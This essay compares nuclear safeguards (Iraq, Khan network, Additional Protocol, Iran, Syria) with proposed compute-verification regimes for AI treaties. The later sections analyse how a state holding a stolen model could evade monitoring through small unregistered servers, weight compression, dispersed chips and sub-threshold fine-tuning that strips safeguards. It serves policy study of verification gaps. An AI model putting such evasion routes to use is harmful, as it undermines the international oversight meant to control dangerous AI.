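Governments rewrote the rules in two rounds. The first followed the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 and produced the Additional Protocol of 1997, while Khan's network was still taking orders. The second followed the exposure of the network in 2003 and 2004 and dealt mainly with exporters, shipping and middlemen. Neither Libya nor Iran had an Additional Protocol in force while it was buying from Khan, so their cases mostly show how well the earlier rules worked.

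### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. About twice a year, inspectors visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre near Baghdad, counted the reactor fuel and found it all there. After Israel bombed Tuwaitha's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium. Baker notes that some of the work went on in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

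Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used at Oak Ridge in the 1940s and then abandoned as too costly. Operators turn a uranium compound into ions (electrically charged atoms) and fire them through a vacuum between the poles of a large magnet, which bends their path into a circle of radius

r = (1/B) · √(2mV/q)

where B is the strength of the magnetic field, m the mass of the ion, V the voltage that accelerates it and q its charge. A uranium-238 ion is about 1.3% heavier than a uranium-235 ion, so its circle is about 0.64% wider. In Iraq's larger machines the radius was 1.2 metres, and after half a turn the two isotopes landed about 15 millimetres apart, in separate collectors.

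The method is slow and uses an enormous amount of electricity, but it needs neither fast rotors nor UF6. The Americans had published much of the design, and export control lists omitted the method because hardly anyone expected a country to revive it. Iraq built most of the equipment itself, with some imported materials. Western intelligence services seem not to have recognised the project before the Gulf War of 1991. An Iraqi defector described it after the war, and in June 1991 inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council photographed trucks carrying off parts of the machines while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The machines had produced little more than a kilogram of low-enriched uranium.

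German engineers had also sold Iraq centrifuge designs derived from Urenco's and helped it build and test a centrifuge, which the inspectors missed too. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to seize the highly enriched reactor fuel that inspectors had been counting and turn it into a bomb between inspections. The war interrupted that plan, and the IAEA learned of it only in 1995.

The IAEA first responded by using powers it already had. In 1992 its Board asked states to send design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear facility, instead of 180 days before uranium arrives. This rule is called modified Code 3.1. The Board also confirmed that the agency could request special inspections, and inspectors later began taking environmental samples.

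North Korea soon showed that these powers depended on a state's consent. In 1992 inspectors compared North Korea's first declaration with their own measurements and found that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Baker counts this as one of the few times a comprehensive agreement revealed something outside its main purpose. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

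### What the Additional Protocol added

To go further, the IAEA needed new legal authority from each state. Its *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) is the template for granting that authority. A state that adopts it must declare many things that contain no uranium, including enrichment research that the government funds or controls, every building on a nuclear site, and 15 kinds of manufacturing and construction. One of these kinds is making centrifuge rotor tubes or assembling centrifuges, and another is building electromagnetic separators like Iraq's. The state must give the location and scale of each such operation. For private enrichment research, it only has to make "every reasonable effort" to supply the information.

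A separate list covers exports of specially designed nuclear equipment, including centrifuge components. Every three months, the exporting state reports what it has exported from this list, how much, and where the recipient intends to use it. Importing states have no such routine duty. The IAEA can ask them to confirm an export that another state has reported, but it cannot use this check on exports that were never reported.

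The protocol also gives inspectors much wider access. They can visit any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or normally two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection. To resolve a question about the state's declarations, they can go to a declared rotor workshop and read its production and shipping records. They can also take environmental samples at any other location they specify in the country. If the samples do not settle the matter, they can look around the location and use radiation detectors.

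These rights have limits. The IAEA may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so a rotor workshop does not get the regular visits that an enrichment plant gets. A state that says it cannot admit inspectors to a workshop or suspect location must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way. It can also ask for managed access, which lets it protect commercial secrets or centrifuge designs by restricting what inspectors see. Wide-area sampling, which might find a plant whose location is unknown, requires separate Board approval.

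If Libya had had an Additional Protocol in force in 1997, it would have had to declare its centrifuge research and the place where it assembled its machines. It still would not have had to report buying drawings or volunteer that it had imported parts, and Pakistan had no protocol requiring it to report exporting them. Libya could also have lied, as it did about its UF6. But inspectors with a tip could have asked to take samples at the workshop without first invoking a special inspection, and keeping the workshop secret would itself have been a violation.

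The protocol was in force in two supplier countries while the network was operating. It took effect in Turkey in 2001 and in South Africa in 2002, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of nuclear policy. Workshops in both countries were making equipment for Libya at the time, and no public account credits either country's declarations with exposing them. The manufacturing list covers rotor tubes and complete centrifuges, but the Turkish firms made motors and magnets, and the South African firm made equipment for handling UF6. Turkey would have had to report exports of specially designed centrifuge motors, but it could report only the exports its government knew about.

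### The changes after 2003

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, some months before the seizure of the *BBC China*. Governments that join promise to use their existing legal powers to search ships and aircraft they suspect of carrying weapons-related cargo. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace counts 116 supporting states. The initiative has no inspectors and creates no new right to board foreign ships on the high seas. American officials credited it with the seizure, but others have said the operation was separate. A search still depends on knowing which ship to stop and which containers to open, and even on the *BBC China*, officials missed the Turkish parts.

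Security Council Resolution 1540, of April 2004, addressed the legal gaps by requiring every UN member to prohibit private actors from acquiring or trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control exports, transit, brokering and financing of related materials. These materials include technology as well as equipment, so the controls also cover drawings. The resolution also binds Pakistan, which is not a party to the NPT. Pakistan passed an export control act in September 2004, the United Arab Emirates passed one in 2007, and Malaysia followed in 2010. A company like SCOPE could now face prosecution at home if it knowingly made centrifuge casings for a secret programme.

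Resolution 1540 is weak because each government decides what counts as an "appropriate" and "effective" law. A Security Council committee reads governments' reports but cannot inspect factories or ports. Egypt, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia still lack export controls in line with the main supplier groups' rules, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace. Indonesia's Additional Protocol requires quarterly export reports, but in August 2024 its regulators were still discussing the control system needed to produce them. The resolution's central prohibition covers people who act without a state's lawful authority. If Pakistani officials approved some of Khan's sales, as they may have done for North Korea, those sales would fall partly outside it.

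In 2004 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted catch-all controls, under which an exporter needs a licence even for unlisted goods if it knows, or the government warns it, that the buyer may use them in a nuclear weapons programme. This was a response to Khan's habit of ordering parts just below the listed specifications. In 2011 the group tightened its conditions for selling enrichment technology. Under the new clause, reproduced by the Turkish research institute EDAM (2012), suppliers should approve such sales only to states with a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, or with another approved safeguards arrangement while the protocol is pending. A regional accounting system counts as such an arrangement, which helps Brazil and Argentina because they inspect each other and have declined the protocol.

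The 2011 rule affects governments that openly ask to buy an enrichment plant, which Khan's customers never did. Catch-all controls are more relevant to those customers but depend on what the exporter knows, and a German metal dealer selling aluminium to a Malaysian car-parts maker had little reason for suspicion. Many developing countries also object that supplier rules restrict peaceful trade that the NPT entitles them to. They have some reason to object, because a control broad enough to cover an ordinary lathe or a bar of aluminium will also delay a lot of legitimate trade.

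In 2004 the IAEA also set up a small unit to analyse nuclear trade. The unit collects suspicious enquiries that companies have received and refused. If a firm in one country gets a request for thousands of steel bellows and a firm in another gets one for the matching magnets, neither enquiry means much alone, but together they suggest a centrifuge programme. Khan's buyers sent out many such enquiries. However, governments and companies share this information voluntarily, and a firm that accepts a dubious order is the least likely to report it.

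Taken together, the reforms would affect a sale like Khan's as follows, if the buyer and the supplier's country had adopted all of them:

| Part of the sale | What it should now trigger | How it could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings sent as computer files | An export licence; a declaration if the buyer's government starts research with them | The seller sends the files privately, and the buyer has no duty to report the purchase |
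| Casings from a shop like SCOPE | An export licence and an entry in the quarterly report | The shop believes, or claims, that they are for oil and gas |
| Transit through Dubai | Local transit controls, and a search if the cargo is suspect | The papers are false and nobody supplies a tip |
| Assembly of centrifuges by the buyer | A declaration under the Additional Protocol | The buyer omits the workshop |
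| UF6 from a state outside the NPT | A report by the buyer, as before | The buyer hides it, and no report from the seller exists to compare |

The hardware faces more checks than it did in 2000, but the drawings face very few, even though export laws now cover them.

### Syria and North Korea

Syria had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1992 but no Additional Protocol. Around 2001 it began building a reactor in the desert at Dair Alzour, near the Euphrates, and disguised it as an ordinary building. Israel learned of it and bombed it in September 2007. The United States released photographs the following April and said North Korea had helped build the reactor, which resembled the plutonium-producing one at Yongbyon. By then Syria had cleared the site and put up a new structure.

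Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles and refused further access. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor. In June 2025, after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad, Syria's interim government agreed to let inspectors return, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace.

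All the reforms of 2003 and 2004 were in place during the last years of the reactor's construction, and none of them stopped it. Resolution 1540 was aimed at private traffickers, but here one government was helping another. North Korea did not belong to the suppliers' group. The Proliferation Security Initiative could have helped only if someone had identified the shipments. Israel and the United States knew about the reactor before the attack but did not tell the IAEA until seven months afterward, when little was left to inspect.

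North Korea is a different sort of failure, because inspectors have not been in the country since April 2009. The IAEA follows its programme mainly through satellite images. In August 2025 it reported that an undeclared enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, appeared to be active, which supports Hecker's suspicion in 2010 that a second plant existed. It also reported that North Korea had started another building at Yongbyon in December 2024, similar to Kangson's in size and internal layout, and had finished the outside by May 2025. North Korean state media photographs of Kim Jong Un touring centrifuge halls helped the agency identify the sites. Satellite images show roofs and cooling units, but not how many centrifuges are running or what level of enrichment they reach.

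Monitoring of sanctions on North Korea has also weakened. In 2024 a Russian veto ended the UN panel of experts that had tracked violations, and 11 governments formed their own team to replace it. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, this team reported in October 2025 that North Korea had stolen designs from South Korea and Britain and used them in several fields, including uranium processing. None of the supplier rules applies to this kind of theft, because no exporter needs a licence and there is no cargo to search.

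### Iran's access since 2021

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006, and again from January 2016 under a deal with six powers that limited its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA's additional monitoring equipment removed. The agency has since said it no longer knows how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran has and cannot reconstruct the record. Khan's network sold these kinds of components, and Iran now makes them itself.

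On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared locations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks later that month. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In November the IAEA told its Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but not to the bombed ones. The Board passed another resolution criticising Iran that month, and Iran cancelled its September agreement with the agency on how to restart inspections.

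A second war began on 28 February 2026 and again damaged nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In late 2026 inspectors had less access in Iran than a year earlier. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*). Inspectors had not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. At an IAEA Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*).

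Iran's government says that the attackers are responsible for the disruption. Its ambassador argued at the time of the Board meeting that the agency's critics were blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. A few days earlier, Iran had told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026)). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, responds that Iran is legally obliged to grant access, as he told the Security Council in October (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Safeguards agreements contain no exemption for war, so Grossi has the better legal case. Iran's worry has some basis, though, since a list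 of where its surviving material is stored could also be used to choose targets.

The IAEA currently cannot inspect an enrichment plant at Isfahan or verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Iran declared the plant in 2025 but has never let inspectors enter it, and the agency is "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Just before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, that would contain roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Comprehensive safeguards are best at counting declared material, but the agency has been unable to count this material for nearly a year and a half.

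### Did safeguards fail because they ignored transfers?

The Khan affair invites the diagnosis that inspectors were watching production while the buyers acquired their technology by transfer. The diagnosis fits Libya well. It fits less well when Iraq and some smaller cases are included:

| Secret activity | Main source of the technology | What first revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic separators | Built at home from published work | A defector and inspections after the 1991 war |
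| Iraq's centrifuges | German engineers and firms | Inspections after the 1991 war |
| Iran's plants at Natanz | Khan's network, then Iran's own workshops | An exile group |
| Libya's centrifuges | Khan's network | Intelligence services |
| Syria's reactor | North Korea | Intelligence services |
| South Korea's laser enrichment experiments in 2000 | South Korean laboratories | South Korea's own disclosure in 2004 |

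All six cases took place under a comprehensive safeguards agreement with no Additional Protocol in force. Inspectors missed all six at first, whether the technology was imported or domestic, because they had little means of finding activity that a state chose not to declare. Iraq's separators are the strongest evidence of this shared fault, since they used no centrifuge parts and even a complete record of international sales of those parts would not have revealed them.

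Baker reports that experts attribute several assumptions to the negotiators of 1970 and 1971, though they cite little evidence. Two were that national intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that building a complete fuel cycle would be too hard for most states. Iraq disproved the first, and Khan's network undermined the second because a state that could not develop a centrifuge could try to buy one. On this reading, transfers made an existing gap in inspections more dangerous.

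A state that develops its own centrifuge spends years on research, with laboratories, prototypes and scientists who may talk, and the Additional Protocol requires it to declare most of this work. A state that buys the technology can skip much of that research, which makes its programme harder to detect, but its foreign suppliers, freight agents and bank transfers can expose it. British and American agencies discovered Libya's programme by following its purchases, but they had no comparable trail to Iraq's separators. Ignoring transfers was therefore only part of the reason safeguards failed. Better tracking of sales would have exposed Libya earlier and might have exposed Iran, but it would have done little about Iraq's main programme.

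### How good is the record since 1997?

Baker reviewed how often nuclear verification systems have missed serious violations. He found no known major failure of comprehensive safeguards agreements supplemented by Additional Protocols, which makes him cautiously optimistic. But he notes that the protocols are "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, because no state is known to have tried to build or run a secret fuel-cycle plant while one was in force.

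A clean record is weak evidence that a detection system works when there have been so few attempts to evade it. If a system detects a secret programme with probability p, its chance of catching all n programmes is pⁿ. A system that detects only half of them would have a 50% chance of a perfect record after one attempt and a 25% chance after two.

The protocol came closest to a real test in Iran between 2016 and 2021. Following tips from other governments, the IAEA used its powers under the protocol to take samples at three undeclared sites and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. This counts in the protocol's favour, because inspectors would have had much more trouble getting in without those powers. But the Board later linked the sites to a programme that ran until the early 2000s, so inspectors were finding the remains of old work. They still do not know where all the material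 went.

Baker also argues that tips from intelligence agencies are irreplaceable because the IAEA has no comprehensive process of its own for finding hidden plants. The protocol lets inspectors act on a tip, but it cannot make a government provide one, and the governments that knew about Libya and Syria waited before telling the IAEA.

The protocol may also have deterred some governments from building secret plants, since they knew inspectors could take samples anywhere. This effect is hard to separate from selection, because most of the states that accepted the protocol, such as Australia, Canada and Japan, were unlikely to build a secret plant anyway. Among the states that caused more concern, Syria never brought the protocol into force, and Iran could stop applying it because it had never ratified it.

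Even for states that accept the protocol, the IAEA often cannot give full assurance. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, which includes finding no sign of undeclared material or activities. For another 61, it was still evaluating whether any existed. This does not mean that it suspected those states, but it had not ruled out a secret plant in any of them.

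States can also refuse the protocol. By June 2025 the number with both agreements had risen to 138, according to the IAEA, but Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had no protocol, and Brazil enriches uranium. The Board approved a protocol for Algeria in 2004, but Algeria did not sign it until 2018, and it was still not in force at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's status list, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. Brazil's government argues that adoption is a sovereign decision and that universal application should wait until the nuclear-weapon states have given up their arsenals. Other governments can respond to a refusal by watching more closely, but a refusal is weak evidence that a state is hiding something, because a state with nothing to hide can refuse for the reasons Brazil gives.

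## What compute verification would check, and how a stolen model passes it

Compute verification so far exists only in proposals. Inspectors who know where the AI chips are and what the chips are computing should notice a forbidden training run. If a state steals a finished model instead of training one, inspectors could notice only that the state is running the model, and their chances of noticing depend mainly on how many copies it runs.

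### From chip logs to a draft treaty

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described how such monitoring might work chip by chip, and later proposals build on its design. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, ask for the transcript behind each snapshot, and repeat parts of the training to check that it leads to those weights. To protect trade secrets, the developer would hand over hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the files instead of the files themselves. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could stockpile chips without the logging software.

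Sampling suits this task because a large training run leaves traces on many chips. Nuclear inspectors use a formula to decide how many drums to open, and the same formula applies here. If a forbidden run used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 chips, and each kept a trace, inspectors would need to examine only about 230 chips for a 90% chance of finding one that was used. If the state used only eight chips, they would need to examine about 25,000 for the same chance.

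A stolen model running on a logged chip would leave a snapshot that the thief could not explain without also stealing the transcript. But Shavit did not design the system to catch theft, and acknowledges that anyone can copy trained weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, because inference needs much less communication between chips than training does. Shavit considers the spread of dangerous models a major problem but leaves it outside the paper's scope, and rejects enforcement on every device because it would require governments to monitor people's personal computers.

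In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart asked how the United States and China might check each other's compliance. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. They think most of the methods they review need years of development, although physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology.

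One favoured method is to limit the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the weights, which requires a very fast network. A finished model mostly needs to receive and send text. Inspectors could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. That would block a large training run and leave inference almost unaffected. A state could therefore run a stolen model inside one of these groups without breaking the limit.

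The most detailed set of rules also comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to stop the development of AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that accept these rules:

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
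|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Smaller training runs above 10²² FLOP | Allowed with advance reporting and inspectors' approval |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| Keeping a cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |
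| Keeping a smaller cluster | Allowed without monitoring |
| Running an existing model | No limit on total operations |

The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to register every larger cluster, with its location, the number and type of chips and any serial numbers, and would update the register every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would monitor chip factories, and the coalition could order up to 20 inspections of suspected sites per country each year, with access within 24 hours.

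These limits are low enough that they would have banned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight verification proposals and found that only four specify thresholds. Those four ban training outright starting at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, so the MIRI draft is the strictest of them.

The draft permits inference so that people can go on using existing AI services, and because Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. If such a model already existed, they write, governments would have to control inference too, which "would require more invasive measures". In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to do much towards creating superintelligence, but models have advanced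 a great deal since then. The plan can withstand theft if the treaty takes effect before there is anything very dangerous to steal, and each new generation of models makes that timing less likely.

The draft also bans some research, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how inspectors might check such a ban, and acknowledges that evaders could use the paper as a guide. Someone who stole a model would have less need to evade the ban, since the stolen weights already incorporate the results of the research.

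### What each check would register

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most systematic account of what inspectors would have to establish. Mauricio Baker, the lead author, also wrote the 2023 review of nuclear verification. In their framework, organisations declare the large chip clusters they own and what they use them for. Inspectors then have to confirm four claims:

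- Declared models and outputs came about in the way the declaration describes.
- Declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- Declared data centers did no other large-scale computing.
- The state has no undeclared data centers, and no scattered chips that add up to one.

If all four are true, every large-scale use of AI compute complies with the rules. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. A state that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest of the four checks, so the system is about as reliable as that check.

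Inspectors could check a state's declared AI work by rerunning random parts of it on computers that both sides trust. If the state ran a stolen model in a declared data center and reported it as a weaker model of its own, the outputs would not match, and the state would have to explain why. If it declared the stolen weights, the outputs would match, but inspectors could ask for the training history, which the state would probably not have. The state might say that it had downloaded a publicly released model, but inspectors could compare its files with the released ones. These checks would make it risky to run a stolen model under a false description, but inspectors could not use them on a model that the state never declared.

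**Required properties.** Inspectors might test whether a declared model can help someone make a biological weapon, or whether its safeguards work. An unaltered stolen copy behaves the same as the original, so it would pass if the original did. If the thief had removed the safeguards, the tests could reveal it, but only if the thief submitted the altered version.

**Unreported work in declared data centers.** Inspectors could measure the chips' power use and compare it with what the declared work should need. They would also look for declared jobs that seemed to run too slowly, since the chips might have spent the extra time on undeclared work. Baker and colleagues expect these external measurements to have significant margins of error. Nobody has built the full system, but suppose inspectors could account for the work of a 10,000-chip data center to within 1%. The state could then use 100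 chips for something else, and the discrepancy would look like measurement error, as a small theft does in a nuclear material balance.

Devices that record the data passing between chips could be more precise. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures a cluster's network traffic so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. If a model fits inside one server, a device outside that server would miss most of its communication. At a few thousand tokens a second, the text passing in and out would come to less than 20 kilobytes a second. The weights would be a much larger file, but they would have to pass the gateway only once, or not at all if someone brought them in on a disk. The proposal does not cover undeclared chips.

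To find hidden data centers, inspectors could track samples of chips from factory to destruction, and intelligence agencies could look for unexplained buildings and power use. But Baker and colleagues suggest that users of small quantities might be exempt from chip tracking, and the MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A state's single server in an ordinary office would not count as a hidden data center under either scheme.

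None of the four claims is about who has a copy of the weights. Copying them takes almost no computing, so the theft itself would not show up in any of these accounts. Baker and colleagues chose to account for compute partly because stored data and algorithms take up so little space that they are harder to track without intrusive searches. They also say their methods do not necessarily cover rules on the general cybersecurity of AI companies.

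### Small deployments

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not cover small deployments of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. They see some benefit in this, because it limits how far governments can intrude. But they say it is unclear whether a frontier model has to run at scale to be dangerous.

They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm all four claims. The layers differ in how well they might detect a small deployment:

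| Layer | Prospects for detecting a small deployment |
|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Possible, because they can record the code and data that a chip uses |
| Devices that tap the network | Possible, if they capture the exchanges between individual chips |
| Power meters and other external sensors | Poor, because the work can fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Poor, because few people need to know |
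| Interviews with staff | Poor, for the same reason |
| National intelligence | Poor, for the same reason, though an agency might learn of it in other ways |

A handful of vetted engineers could operate one server, far fewer people than it takes to develop a model like GPT-4. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Neither list includes everyone who built and maintained the data centers.

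The two more promising layers are also the least ready. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, sometimes on very small budgets. An unfixable flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. The most capable network taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. Even then, neither layer would reveal anything about an old or smuggled chip without the necessary equipment. Baker and colleagues therefore say only that these two layers might verify rules on small deployments.

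### One server for a year

A rough calculation shows how little computing a thief might need. Suppose the stolen model has one trillion weights but uses only 100 billion for each token. Many large models work this way because they contain groups of weights called experts and send each token through only a few of these groups.

A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, 80 per chip, which is too little for the stolen model's two terabytes of weights. The thief can compress each weight from two bytes to half a byte, losing some accuracy. This reduces the file to 500 gigabytes and leaves 140 for the text the model is processing. Eight H100s would have cost about $250,000 in 2025.

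**Operations per token.** Each weight in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about

2 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

This leaves out the work of relating each token to the text before it, which can be considerable in very long documents but would not change the order of magnitude.

**A year of use.** An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so suppose that they average 10% of this speed. In a year of 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, the server performs

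8 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10²² FLOP.

That is one fortieth of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the MIRI draft prohibits training. The server would process about 125 billion tokens in the year, or 4,000 a second. If one copy of the model working on a task processes 40 tokens a second, the server can run about 100 copies continuously.

The result does not depend much on the assumed 10%. If all eight chips ran at full speed all year, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, a quarter of the threshold. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on this chip, they would reach half the threshold. The comparison also counts inference, but the threshold applies only to training, so the thief's official total would be zero.

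The rule of six operations per weight and token counts only the weights in use, so training this model on 20 trillion tokens would have taken

6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is twelve times the threshold and nearly 500 times what the server does in a year. An agreement that reliably prevented the training run could therefore fail to detect a year of intensive use by someone who stole the trained model.

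Memory constrains the thief more than speed does. The MIRI draft also counts a cluster as large if it has more memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. The compressed model and a version with one byte per weight both fit easily within that memory limit. The full version needs two terabytes, so a state that wanted to run it would have to register the cluster or break the rule. Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit with training in mind. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes illegal training on unregistered chips impractical, but the same chips could run a finished model immediately.

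The thief could also modify the model. Under the draft, further training below 10²² FLOP needs no report. For this model, that allows about 17 billion tokens of extra training, a large amount for teaching it a new specialty or removing its safeguards. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. Adjusting all trillion weights would take much more memory than 16 chips have, so a thief with only 16 would have to train a small set of additional weights instead.

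Stealing a model would give a state a head start, but perhaps not a lasting one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over two years after a model was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a state could legally train its equal within the 10²⁴ threshold. The ban on research is meant to slow this trend. If it succeeded, the theft would be worth more, because honest states would have to wait longer to match the stolen model.

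### When the thief needs a data center

A hundred copies might be enough to look for weaknesses in an enemy's software, advise a small weapons programme or help engineers study how the model works, but not to run an economy. At the rate in the example, offering the stolen model to 100 million people who each used 10,000 tokens a day would take about 2,900 servers with 23,000 chips, even if demand never varied. The state would have to house, power and cool those servers, and the proposals cover facilities of that size.

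Koopmanschap and Barten examined how easy data centers of different sizes are to find. The table combines their results with the example, assuming a power demand of about one kilowatt per chip:

| H100s | Copies running at once | Power | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 8 kW | Nothing unusual |
| 100 | 1,250 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units |
| 1,000 | 12,500 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
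| 10,000 | 125,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building |
| 100,000 | 1.25 million | 100 MW | A very large facility that is difficult to conceal |

The MIRI draft would require a state to register all of these except the eight-chip server. Registration depends on the state's honesty, and outsiders would have trouble finding an unregistered cluster until it reached about 10,000 chips. That figure comes mainly from one program that identifies data centers in satellite images. It detected every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a small number, and intelligence agencies may well do better, but nobody was trying to hide these facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried hard to conceal its chips might hide 10,000, and they do not completely rule out 100,000.

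Inference is also easier to disperse than training. Copies of a model can work on separate tasks without exchanging data, so a state could divide 1,000 chips among about 60 sites with no more than 16 at each. The MIRI draft forbids states from breaking up clusters to avoid registration, and Baker and colleagues' definition of a large cluster includes scattered chips under one owner's control. The state would therefore be violating the rules, but satellite images would be little help in proving it. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, chip tracking and informants.

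The number of chips a state could hide depends on how many are already missing from the records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which put the worldwide total at 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. This is a generous upper limit on what one state could have hidden, since the missing chips probably belong to many owners. But even 1% of them, if each matched an H100, could run 125,000 copies of the model in the example.

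A large country might not need hidden chips. If China has 1.12 million chips, 10,000 is less than 1% of its total, and it could place them in declared data centers among chips doing legitimate work. Inspectors would see the building and the power use, but to discover the stolen model they would also have to establish which model the chips were running. They would have a reasonable chance at this scale, because falsifying the records of 10,000 chips for a year is much harder than falsifying those of eight. In a smaller country with only a few thousand chips, the same operation would take up most of the national supply, and the state would struggle to explain what the chips were doing.

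Compute verification would therefore be most useful against a thief who wanted to use the model throughout an economy or an army. It would also make it harder for a thief to train a more powerful successor, because that would require another large training run. It would offer very little protection against a state that wanted a few hundred copies for a secret project. For uses that needed between about a hundred and ten thousand chips, the outcome would depend on how completely inspectors had traced existing chips before the agreement began.

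## Where the nuclear comparison holds for AI models and where it fails

A.Q. Khan sold his customers the means to produce bomb material, and they still had to produce it. A state that steals a trained AI model gets the product. But states can also acquire training code, chips or the outputs of someone else's model, and those transfers resemble Khan's sales more closely. The nearest matches are:

| Nuclear item | AI equivalent | What the nuclear recipient must still do | What the AI recipient must still do |
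|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge drawings and manuals | Training methods and code | Build the machines, then enrich uranium | Obtain chips and data, then train |
| Centrifuge parts | Smuggled chips | Assemble the machines, then enrich | Install the chips, then train |
| Low-enriched uranium | Another model's outputs, used as training data | Enrich further | Train on the outputs |
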